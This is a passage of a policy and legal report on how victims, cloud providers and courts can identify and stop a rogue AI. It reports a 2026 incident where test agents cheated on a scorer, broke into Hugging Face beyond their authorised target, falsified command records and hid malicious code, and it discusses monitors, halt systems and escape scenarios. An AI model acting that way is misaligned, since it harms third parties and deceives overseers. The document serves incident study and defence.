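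An AI's goals can also come from its training, which is even harder for a victim to see. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden library, copied the answer and earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Someone attacked by an AI with this tendency could consider all their enemies and rivals and still find no reason for the attack.

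The AI may also be mistaken about what the target can offer. An agent that organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be running the programs the test had told agents to attack. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning but could not work out why some agents believed this.

### Different goals, same first steps

Passwords, money and computing power are useful for almost any purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Because of this tendency, the early stages of an intrusion are a poor guide to motive. A criminal gang might steal access to a cloud account to mine cryptocurrency, and a rogue AI might steal it to run copies of itself, but the theft could look the same in the logs.

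80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes METR's study of four leading AI companies. METR concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power. A defender who caught a model doing this would still not know what the computing power was for.

In July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. This could easily have been preparation for a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder corrupts software that other people download. Hugging Face checked its published packages and found no tampering. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its moves were familiar.

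An intruder's goal may become clearer later. Thieves have to turn what they stole into money, for example, and the payments may be traceable. But a defender who waits for that evidence gives a rogue AI more time to spread.

### Effort out of proportion to the reward

Human attackers have limited time and risk prison, so investigators tend to expect an elaborate attack to have a valuable target. This is only a rough guide even for humans, some of whom break into computers out of curiosity or spite. It is less reliable for AI agents, which don't get bored and can't be sent to prison. OpenAI said in its first account that the models had gone "to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The models cheated on a test by using previously unknown software flaws, which spies and criminals pay well for.

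Investigators also expect culprits to benefit personally, but some of the agents gave up their own chance of success to help others. They volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their tasks, so that the rest could learn how the test worked. One agent agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, even though it had a very large budget left. Investigators would have learned very little about why that agent acted by asking what it stood to gain.

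### What the July agents wanted

Hugging Face and OpenAI both described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work.

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program using a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which let them cheat on any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, the agents believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked, so they could trick it.

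OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had already worked out. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to get past a safeguard that did not exist, and no victim could reasonably have guessed this.

The main figures on motive come from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives in each agent's written reasoning, and an agent could have several.

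| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the two most common reasons. The model assigned each agent a main motive, which was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 per cent of them and to get solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent.

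This split is only approximate. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered some of the attackers. The two leading motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to study the scorer. The sample also covers agents that joined an attack others had started. Many had no clear plan. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped only that other agents' logs might contain something new.

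Still, this account is probably more accurate than the simpler one about stolen solutions. It is based on what the agents wrote as they decided to join, and it explains why agents that already had the flags kept going. Hugging Face had to infer the motive from actions and files, and the five datasets fit either explanation.

The difference could matter to a defender. If the agents had wanted only solutions, removing the test data from Hugging Face might have ended their interest in the company. Agents trying to understand the scorer also had a reason to attack OpenAI, which was running it. Agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems later that month, but the independent review did not cover that attack.

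### Recorded reasoning as evidence of motive

In some ways, an AI's motives are easier to establish than a person's. OpenAI had the agents' instructions, which were to use only the specified flaw. This is good evidence that nobody had ordered them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI also had a record of the agents' reasoning, in which one agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Prosecutors seldom have such direct evidence that a human suspect knew the limits and ignored them.

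Although some agents falsified the record of their commands, the agents also seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which makes it more credible than the rest of the transcripts. The reasoning may still misstate why a model acted, as the simulations of the AISI incident suggested, and future models may be more careful about what they write if they expect investigators to read it.

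The transcripts also contain far too much text for people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the reviewers' AI assistants could misjudge what they read. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The first AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the plan.

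A more basic limitation is that the developer holds this evidence. The victim has to identify the developer before requesting the records, so they usually arrive too late to help with identification. The records may also never become public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting to AI incident databases is voluntary and that the databases usually omit agents' reasoning.

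Some experts regard great skill used on a trivial objective as a sign of an AI. This mismatch could help investigators earlier, but only if they know the objective. In hindsight, the July attack fits the description well. At the time, the skill alone led Hugging Face to suspect a frontier lab, but not a particular one. An objective may also seem trivial only because investigators have misunderstood it. Solutions to hacking tests, for example, could be useful to a spy who wants to learn how to break into similar software.

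### METR's call for investigations into causes

In late July, METR urged AI companies to systematically record incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

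METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did and why, including whether they deceived people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants investigators to trace the behaviour to its causes, such as particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address them. For this, investigators need permission to run the models, reproduce the incident, interview staff and search the training data. They could also test directly where a motive came from by removing parts of the training data and seeing how the model's behaviour changes, which has no real equivalent for a human suspect.

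The review by Wijk and colleagues was much narrower. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main research model. Their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, so the only detailed account of its origins comes from OpenAI. That account is plausible and fairly self-critical, but no outsider has checked it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the review. The reviewers stand by their conclusions, but say that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

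A commenter on the version that Wijk and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't agree. Such access seems reasonable for serious incidents, since a developer has an interest in how the public understands its model's motives.

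METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Either would probably be too slow to guide a victim in the first few days, but the findings could help the next victim. Before July, few companies would have suspected that an intruder wanted to cheat on an AI test. A company that now finds someone searching its servers for test data has good reason to ask the major developers whether they are running that test.

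## What cloud and model providers may suspend on suspicion

An investigator who can't explain what an attacker wants may still know which rented computer the attack came from. The company that owns the computer can often switch it off the same day. The company's customers have agreed by contract to let it suspend them on suspicion, so it doesn't need a warrant or a theory about who is responsible.

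### What the contracts allow

The customer agreement for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets the company suspend an account immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, or "could be fraudulent." AWS therefore needs only reasonable grounds to think fraud is possible, which is a lower standard than the civil court test of whether fraud probably occurred. It is close to the reasonable suspicion police need for a brief stop, although suspending an account can shut down a whole business.

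The agreement also makes customers responsible for almost everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it. AWS can therefore act once it has identified the account, without working out whether an employee, a thief or an AI is using it.

A customer can sue after a suspension, but the contract makes it hard to win. AWS suspended Parler, a social network, in January 2021 over violent posts, and Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to order its service restored. The judge refused, partly because the agreement allowed AWS to act immediately over a breach that Parler had not denied. The current agreement generally caps AWS's liability at 12 months' fees and excludes lost profits.

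Microsoft's online subscription agreement, which covers its Azure cloud, sets tighter limits on suspension, which may affect only the minimum necessary part of the service and last only as long as the problem does. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* and *Policy violations FAQ* describe Google's procedure. The table compares these three providers with OpenAI's consumer terms, which have one of the broadest triggers for suspension.

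| Provider | What can trigger a suspension | Notice | Customer's data | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | A security risk, possible fraud or liability, or a serious breach | At the time of suspension | No promised period for retrieving data if AWS goes on to terminate for cause | None in the suspension clause |
| Microsoft | A breach of its terms, or a need to prevent unauthorised access to customer data | Beforehand, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act at once | Microsoft may delete it if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 60 days | None in the suspension clause |
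| Google Cloud | A breach of its terms, which automated scans may detect | Usually a warning first, but possibly none in a security emergency | Google marks a project for deletion after nine months' suspension | Online form |
| OpenAI | A breach of its terms, a legal duty, or use that could harm anyone | No fixed period | OpenAI may delete the account | Online form |

Microsoft's agreement dates from March 2019, and large customers often have separate contracts. For generative AI, Microsoft's *For Online Services* lets the company limit access if it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that a customer has broken its rules. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a log of contract changes, a revision to Google's terms detected on 3 September 2026 expanded the grounds on which Google may suspend customers it considers a financial or behavioural risk.

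### Following an abuse report

Suppose a hospital finds that someone is attacking it from a Google Cloud IP address. It reports the address, the times of the attack and some of its logs through Google's abuse form. The times matter because cloud companies reassign addresses between customers. With the address and times, Google can look up which project (its unit for a customer's machines and data) was using the address, and compare the report with its own data. Its automated scans already consider a project's past usage and whether it behaves like known malicious projects.

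Google then normally emails the project's owner a warning and asks for a fix. Older versions of its main contract gave the customer 24 hours to comply, and AWS has told customers to answer abuse notices within 24 hours or risk suspension. If the owner does nothing, Google may suspend the project, which shuts down its workloads. Google Cloud says an owner who appeals should get an answer within two business days "in most cases". The FAQ gives no timeframe for acting on a victim's report, so the hospital can't tell whether a suspension would take hours or days.

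A warning makes sense if the customer has made a mistake or a thief has hijacked the account. But if a rogue AI rented the account, it would receive the warning and could move its work elsewhere. It could also appeal with an invented business justification, since Google asks for a justification from customers who think its scans have misjudged them. A provider that suspects an AI with no operator should probably treat the case as an emergency and skip the warning. If it can copy the machine's memory and disks within minutes, it should do so before suspending the account.

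Suspending one person's account may not stop a project's machines. Google advises customers to give each project more than one owner, so that the project keeps running if Google disables one owner's account. An AI could take the same precaution.

### Stopping a model's output within 35 seconds

A developer can act faster on models it runs itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It uses a central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. When a job next requests output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run and refuses the request if someone has ordered a halt.

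The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The system refuses all requests by default if it fails or someone tampers with it. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated monitor gives the order. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A faster off switch would have saved little time, because most of the delay came after the review began.

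OpenAI has a rule for this kind of delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that window. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since staff must find a reason to let the run continue. That seems right for a research lab, where a false alarm mostly wastes computing time, but it would be harder to justify for a hospital's servers.

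OpenAI has less control over customers who build its models into their own software. Its guide for these customers, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the company can automatically block some requests but can only send an alert for others. The monitoring doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks still apply.

### What providers may inspect and share

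Providers have more freedom to shut down a workload than to inspect it. AWS promises not to access customers' content except when necessary to run its services or obey the law. It can still see bills and network connections, so it might notice a new customer renting hundreds of processors on a stolen card. Model providers may look more closely. SaaSGuard's *Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of Google's terms, notes that Google may log customers' prompts for review if its tools detect possible abuse.

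In the United States, the main limit on sharing what a provider finds is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It does little to stop a provider from examining data on its own service. But it bars companies that serve the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications, which can include material that customers store or process on rented machines. Four exceptions matter most here:

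- The customer consents.
- The provider needs to disclose the contents to protect its own rights or property.
- The provider came across the contents inadvertently, they appear to concern a crime, and it gives them to the police.
- The provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure to the government.

Hijacked accounts are the easy case, because the real owner will usually consent. The emergency exception would probably cover an AI attacking a hospital. An AI that quietly copied itself between servers might not fall under any of the four exceptions, particularly if the provider found it through a deliberate search. No court seems to have decided whether the Act protects an account that an AI opened for itself under a false name.

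The Act is looser about account records, such as a customer's name and connection times. A provider may give these to another company, but it needs legal process or an exception to give them to the police. Under this Act alone, a cloud company could therefore tell Hugging Face who had rented an attacking server more easily than it could tell the FBI.

A contract can be stricter than the Act. AWS promises not to disclose content to governments or third parties unless necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. Read literally, this promise rules out some emergency disclosures that the Act permits but doesn't require.

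The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies clearer protection when warning each other. It let them share technical signs of an attack, such as malware and internet addresses, despite other laws, and shielded them from lawsuits over the sharing. They had to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Congress let the law lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it in November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has extended it again, companies that shared such data after that date must rely on the older exceptions.

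European law gives providers a similar mixture of freedom and duty. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The Digital Services Act doesn't require hosting companies, including cloud providers, to monitor everything their customers do, but they can become liable if they know about illegal content and fail to act quickly. When they restrict a customer over illegal or forbidden content, they generally have to explain why and say whether they used automated tools to decide.

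American and EU law differ most in emergencies. American law permits a provider to tell the authorities about a danger to life, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting company to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. Neither rule was written for runaway AI, and a provider might not recognise a threat to life in an AI that was still gathering computing power.

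### Proposals to verify foreign customers

A provider that knew who its customers were could investigate a suspicious account faster. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and disappeared before investigators could trace them.

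The department published a detailed proposal in January 2024. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and verify the customer's identity. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order stayed in force, but the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule on customer identification.

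Such a rule would probably help more with investigations than with prevention. It would leave records for the police and make opening accounts in bulk under invented foreign names harder. But it wouldn't require the same checks on American customers, so an AI with a stolen American identity could avoid them. An AI that hijacked an account would be using an identity the provider had already verified.

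### Where suspension fails

Suspension can remove an intruder from a hijacked account, but it also cuts off the account's owner. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used another company's customer sandbox as a base. Suspending a customer in that position would punish a victim, and the AI could move to another machine it had a password for.

An AI could also spread its work over many small accounts, none of which looks suspicious alone. Suppose it opened 40 accounts a day and the provider suspended each one after two days. About 80 would be running at any time. If the provider suspended them after six hours on average, about ten would still be running. To do better, the provider would have to link the accounts and stop new ones from opening. OpenAI's investigators look for patterns across accounts for this reason, according to 日本時事新聞, and Anthropic banned the accounts behind GTG-1002 as it found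 them.

Some providers won't cooperate. Bulletproof hosting companies attract criminals by ignoring abuse reports, and the US Treasury sanctioned one of them, Russia's Aeza Group, in July 2025. Providers that aren't criminal can also be less helpful. The hacker knaithe, for instance, relied on DeepSeek's more permissive model. If an AI runs on its own hardware, or on stolen machines in an office basement, there may be no provider to contact.

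### Whether frontier models create a chokepoint

Bollinger and colleagues are more optimistic about the providers' position. They argue that AI systems increasingly gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer, which uses a lot of computing power, so every step an agent with frontier abilities takes must pass through a few cloud providers. They call this the "inference chokepoint" (inference means running a trained model). If they are right, those providers could stop a rogue AI by refusing its requests.

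This argument is convincing for an agent that calls a model on its developer's servers. Such an agent may control thousands of hijacked machines, but it can't operate without the model, so the developer could disable it everywhere by refusing its calls. The July agents depended on OpenAI's servers in this way, which is one reason OpenAI could eventually shut them down.

The argument is much less convincing for an AI that has a copy of its own weights or switches to an open-weight model. Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 itself, and an attacker could do the same. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines, and warn that the opportunity for detection may be disappearing. The AI would still need suitable chips, many of which cloud companies own, but it could also run in smaller data centres that are harder to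 find.

The chokepoint therefore works best against an AI that someone could already switch off. It is still worth using because a misbehaving agent may depend on a hosted model for some time before it can do without one. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the companies best placed to see this traffic are not the ones now monitoring for AI safety risks, and want formal arrangements for sharing data with independent monitors.

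### The costs of wrongful suspension

In 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google had disabled the account of Mark, a father in San Francisco, after its software flagged photos of his toddler's swollen groin as child abuse. He had taken the photos because a nurse asked for them before a medical appointment, and his phone had uploaded them automatically. He lost his email, stored photos and phone service. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but they had trouble telling him because the phone number and email address they had for him no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him.

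Mark had a personal account, not a rented server, but his case shows how badly an appeal can go when a company trusts its first judgement. Businesses can lose more than he did. *Urgent*, a post by etgar on Google's customer forum, describes an unexplained suspension that disrupted software used by Pilates studios, though it gives only the customer's side. The harm is better documented for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund whose private cloud Google deleted by mistake in May 2024. More than half a million members couldn't use their online accounts for about a week, and UniSuper needed backups held with another provider to recover. Google didn't delete the cloud on suspicion, but a false alarm about a similar customer could do comparable damage.

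The provider bears only a small part of such costs, because contracts like AWS's limit what customers can recover, but it risks losing customers if it suspends them carelessly. The outside victims of an attack usually have no contract with the provider, so it faces less commercial pressure to act quickly on their behalf. These incentives probably make providers too slow to suspend large customers, whose business they value, and too quick to suspend small ones.

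A partial suspension would often be a better first step than a full one. AWS's contract allows it to suspend any portion of its services, and Microsoft's limits any suspension to the minimum necessary. A provider could block a suspected machine's outgoing connections and new rentals while leaving its data intact and giving the owner a few hours to prove who they are. An innocent business might still lose sales during those hours, but it could then resume operating.

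## Court orders against machines whose operators are unknown

A cloud company can switch off its own hardware, but a rogue AI might run on computers it has broken into, such as a school's or a dentist's. The owners may not know about the break-in, and a defender who can't reach them generally needs a court's permission to enter their machines. American courts have dealt with this problem since at least 2011 in cases about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. In several of these cases, nobody could identify the operator.

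### What a private victim may not do

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2015), makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and take information from it or damage it. The Act exempts law enforcement but not victims defending themselves. If a hospital traces an attack to a dentist's hijacked computer, it may block that computer from its own network, but it may not log in and delete the attacker's program. WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance on Cyber Incidents* quotes official advice from 2015 that such access is probably illegal "regardless of motive".

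Congress has twice declined to change this. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* lists the difficulty of attribution among the objections to a bill that would have allowed some counter-hacking. That concern seems justified, since the hospital in this example would be tampering with another victim's computer.

Since August 2026, companies that work for the government have had a partial exception. A US presidential memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), sets up a programme in which vetted American companies may break into the systems of foreign crime groups if federal officials approve each operation in writing. The memorandum treats a foreign group as independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows a connection, so a company need not first rule out a connection to a foreign state.

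The programme would help little against a rogue AI on hacked American machines. A company must stop if it finds it has entered a computer in the United States, and an AI with no operator may not count as a "foreign group". The law firm Cooley warns in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) that participants could still face lawsuits at home and prosecution abroad. It adds that a hosting company might not notice an authorised operation on its network until something breaks. The hosting company's staff could then mistake the operation for an attack, giving investigators another false lead.

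*Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office, describes a bill that would go further. It would let the president issue American hackers letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privately owned warships.

### How courts act without a named suspect

A search warrant requires probable cause about a place and its contents. Rule 41, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, requires the warrant to identify the person or property that officers will search. Officers may seize evidence of a crime, its proceeds, or property used to commit it, even if they don't know who committed it. A judge can approve the warrant by telephone, and officers then have up to 14 days to carry it out.

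The government or a company can also sue the unknown operators in civil court as "John Does" and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant without telling the defendants if waiting for their reply would cause immediate and irreparable harm. *Declaration of Special Agent Aaron O. Francis* (2016) supported such a request against Avalanche, a network that criminals used to distribute malware. The court papers identified the defendants only by the nicknames "flux" and "flux2" and were sealed to avoid warning them.

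A restraining order generally lasts 14 days unless the judge extends it. To get a longer injunction, the plaintiff must try to notify the defendants, usually by emailing the addresses they gave when they registered domain names. Botnet operators rarely turn up in court, so the plaintiff tends to win by default. The order still has an effect because domain registries and hosting companies obey it.

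Microsoft used this method in 2020 against Necurs, a botnet that had infected about nine million computers. Its investigators had tracked the botnet for eight years and worked out how the malware generated new domain names. They predicted more than six million names it would generate over the next 25 months, so that registries could block them. The judge granted the first order on 5 March. *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2021) records a preliminary injunction on 31 March and a default judgment in September 2021, with the defendants still unnamed.

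Google has since won a similar injunction against 25 unnamed defendants over BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Preliminary Injunction Order*). Orders like these cut a botnet's communications but usually leave the malware on the infected machines, because a private company still has no right to access them.

### Takedowns from Coreflood to Gootloader

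The table covers the main US government operations. Most of the investigations' start dates are not public, so the last column also shows how long the malware or hacking had been active.

| Operation | What officials knew about the operators | What the court allowed | Machines | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | No names | Taking over 29 domains and telling infected American machines to stop the malware | Hundreds of thousands | In use for nearly ten years; order one day after the suit, action within about a day |
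| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | One named Russian, and others known by nicknames | Redirecting infected machines to a substitute server | 500,000 to 1 million worldwide | In use for 32 months; order two days after the suit, action two days later |
| Exchange servers, 2021 | A group, but no named individuals | Copying and deleting the intruders' back doors | Hundreds | Order 38 days after Microsoft disclosed the flaws; results announced four days later |
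| Qakbot, 2023 | No public names | Redirecting infected machines and sending them an uninstaller | Over 700,000 found, including 200,000 in the United States | In use for 15 years; warrant and removal in August 2023 |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | A group that officials say China paid | Telling the malware to delete itself | About 4,258 in the United States | First warrant 11 months after researchers took over a control server; removal took about five months |
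| Home and office routers, April 2026 | A Russian military intelligence unit | Collecting evidence, resetting routers and closing the intruders' way in | Routers in more than 23 states | Hacking since at least 2024 |
| Gootloader, November 2026 | No public names | Removing malware and seizing domains | Over 100 servers | In use for eight years |

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords, and sent it to a central server. The Department of Justice sued 13 John Does on 11 April 2011. A judge let the government replace the criminals' server with its own, which answered each infected American machine with an instruction to stop running the malware. Coreflood started again whenever the owner restarted the computer, so the server had to keep repeating the instruction.

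The Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* reports that the American part of the botnet soon shrank by nearly 90 per cent. In the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), filed 11 days after the order, prosecutors told the judge about the operation's early effects and their efforts to notify victims and serve the defendants.

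eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs* reports that the FBI got written consent from each victim before sending a command to uninstall Coreflood, and that it expected great difficulty reaching everyone.

Gameover Zeus was harder to disrupt because its infected machines passed commands to one another instead of relying on a central server. The FBI had identified its leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he was in Russia, where the FBI couldn't arrest him. The Justice Department named him in its lawsuit, but the operation worked much as it had for Coreflood. By July 2014, the department said criminals had lost control of nearly all the active machines, though the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31 per cent.

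### The 2016 change to Rule 41

Before December 2016, a federal judge could usually authorise searches only within the judge's own district, one of 94 in the country. That was a problem if a suspect hid a computer's location. In 2013, a judge in Houston refused the FBI a warrant partly because nobody knew where the target computer was. Investigators might have needed dozens of warrants for a botnet spread across the country.

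The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) describes the proposal to remove both obstacles. Under the amended rule, a judge in any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred can authorise remote searches outside that district. The judge can do so only if someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location, or if the investigation concerns damage to hacked computers in five or more districts.

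In 2017 the Department of Justice obtained a warrant under the new rule to disrupt the Kelihos botnet. It also had a civil order, but sought the warrant "in an abundance of caution", in case a court later decided that redirecting victims' computers counted as searching or seizing them.

In early 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to plant web shells, small programs that give an intruder remote control of a server. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, but other hackers soon exploited them too. On 9 April, a judge in Texas let the FBI enter hundreds of servers using the passwords of one group's web shells, copy the shells as evidence and delete them. The owners had not consented, and the FBI told them afterwards.

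Later operations followed that pattern. In the takedown of Qakbot, malware that ransomware gangs used to get into networks, the FBI locked the operators out of part of their own system and sent infected machines an uninstaller that removed only Qakbot. Prosecutors did not publicly charge the man they regard as Qakbot's leader until May 2025, 21 months later.

PlugX, a spying program, had a built-in self-delete command. In September 2023, Sekoia, a French security company, took over the internet address of one of PlugX's control servers, and French police later worked with Sekoia to send the command to infected machines. The FBI tested the command and used it in the United States under nine successive warrants, the last expiring on 3 January 2025.

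The router operation of April 2026 was careful. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, officials tested their commands extensively on the affected router models and did not collect users' content. Owners could undo the changes by resetting their routers.

The latest operation, against Gootloader, became public on 12 November 2026. Gootloader infected the computers of people who downloaded files from hacked websites, and its operators sold ransomware gangs access to those computers. The Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) puts the losses at about $28.8 million across at least 44 American victims. Officials cleaned over 100 servers, but the FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026) reports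 more than 1,000 infected sites. One server can host many sites, so the share left infected is unclear.

Technical work delayed these cases more than the courts did. Judges granted the Coreflood and Gameover Zeus orders within two days of the lawsuits, but investigators needed far longer to find the infected machines, understand the malware and test a safe way to remove it. The Exchange case moved fastest, probably because the web shells were simple and their passwords were known.

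### Applying Rule 41 to a runaway AI

Much of Rule 41 would fit a case in which an AI with no operator had copied itself onto 300 hacked company servers in 12 states.

| Requirement | Would investigators meet it? |
|---|---|
| Damaged computers in at least five districts, or a concealed location | Almost certainly. The law defines damage broadly enough to cover tampering with a server's programs |
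| Probable cause that the machines hold evidence or property used in a crime | Probably, if traffic or files tie each machine to the AI |
| A description of the property | Yes, with a list of addresses, but copies on unlisted machines could fall outside the warrant |
| Completion within 14 days | Yes for one sweep, but new copies might need new warrants |
| Reasonable efforts to notify owners | Yes, through internet providers if necessary |
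| A crime | Uncertain if no person meant the AI to break in |

The last row describes the most serious difficulty. The five-district provision applies only to investigations of a particular computer-damage offence, and each version of that offence requires a person who deliberately caused damage or entered a computer without permission. If the AI had no operator, there may be no such person, as was apparently true of the Hugging Face attack.

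Early in an investigation, this may not matter. Officials could truthfully tell a judge that they suspected a human hacker, because humans are behind most intrusions. Good attribution might then weaken their case, because once they had shown that nobody had directed the AI, they would have less reason to say they were investigating this crime.

Investigators could look for another offence, such as stealing the model's weights or knowingly renting servers for the AI. The provision on concealed locations covers any crime, so it might apply where the five-district provision doesn't. Police can also search without a warrant when someone's life is in immediate danger, but no court seems to have applied that exception to entering hundreds of computers remotely.

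A plaintiff seeking a civil order has to sue someone. A company could sue the unknown people who control an AI as John Does, but if no such people exist, the company has no defendant. The government could avoid this problem through civil forfeiture, in which the property itself is the defendant. Officials could proceed against a domain name or a server, though they would still have to link it to a crime.

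A judge would probably stretch the existing rules to stop an AI that was attacking hospitals, but might not for one that was only gathering computing power, even though removing it at that stage would be easier. Congress could settle the matter by allowing warrants against software that breaks into computers, whether or not a person directs it.

### Copies in other countries

When the US Justice Department proposed changing the Rule 41 provisions on warrants in 2013, it said the amendment did not claim to authorise searches of computers in foreign countries. If the AI hid a machine's location, agents might still enter a foreign computer by mistake.

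The usual remedy is for each country to act against the machines on its own territory. The Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes an operation in late August 2026 against a botnet that had existed since 2003. CrowdStrike redirected the botnet's traffic, American agencies seized domains in the United States, and Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains hosted in Europe. Officials named no operator. The department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets* describes another 2026 case, in which authorities acted against the control servers of four botnets while Canada and Germany pursued their operators.

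Some countries give their police similar powers. According to Malwarebytes' *Nearly 15,000 infected websites cleaned in SocGholish crackdown* (2026), Dutch authorities used their hacking powers in June to remove malware from infected sites, as part of an international operation that cleaned 14,971 sites.

Coordination on this scale takes time. The Avalanche takedown followed an investigation that began in Germany and lasted more than four years. A rogue AI could also favour machines in countries that won't cooperate. Whether another state may then act there without that country's consent is a question of international law.

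### What deletion might destroy

Rule 41 allows officers to search for, seize and copy information, but does not mention deleting it. In the Exchange case, the FBI copied each web shell before removing the original, which made the deletion look more like an ordinary seizure.

Investigators would need about 22 hours to copy a model with one terabyte of weights over a connection of 100 megabits per second. They wouldn't need the weights from every machine, since matching hashes would show that two copies were identical. They would still want each machine's logs, stolen passwords and memory, which might reveal where other copies were. Shutting a machine down erases most of what is in its memory.

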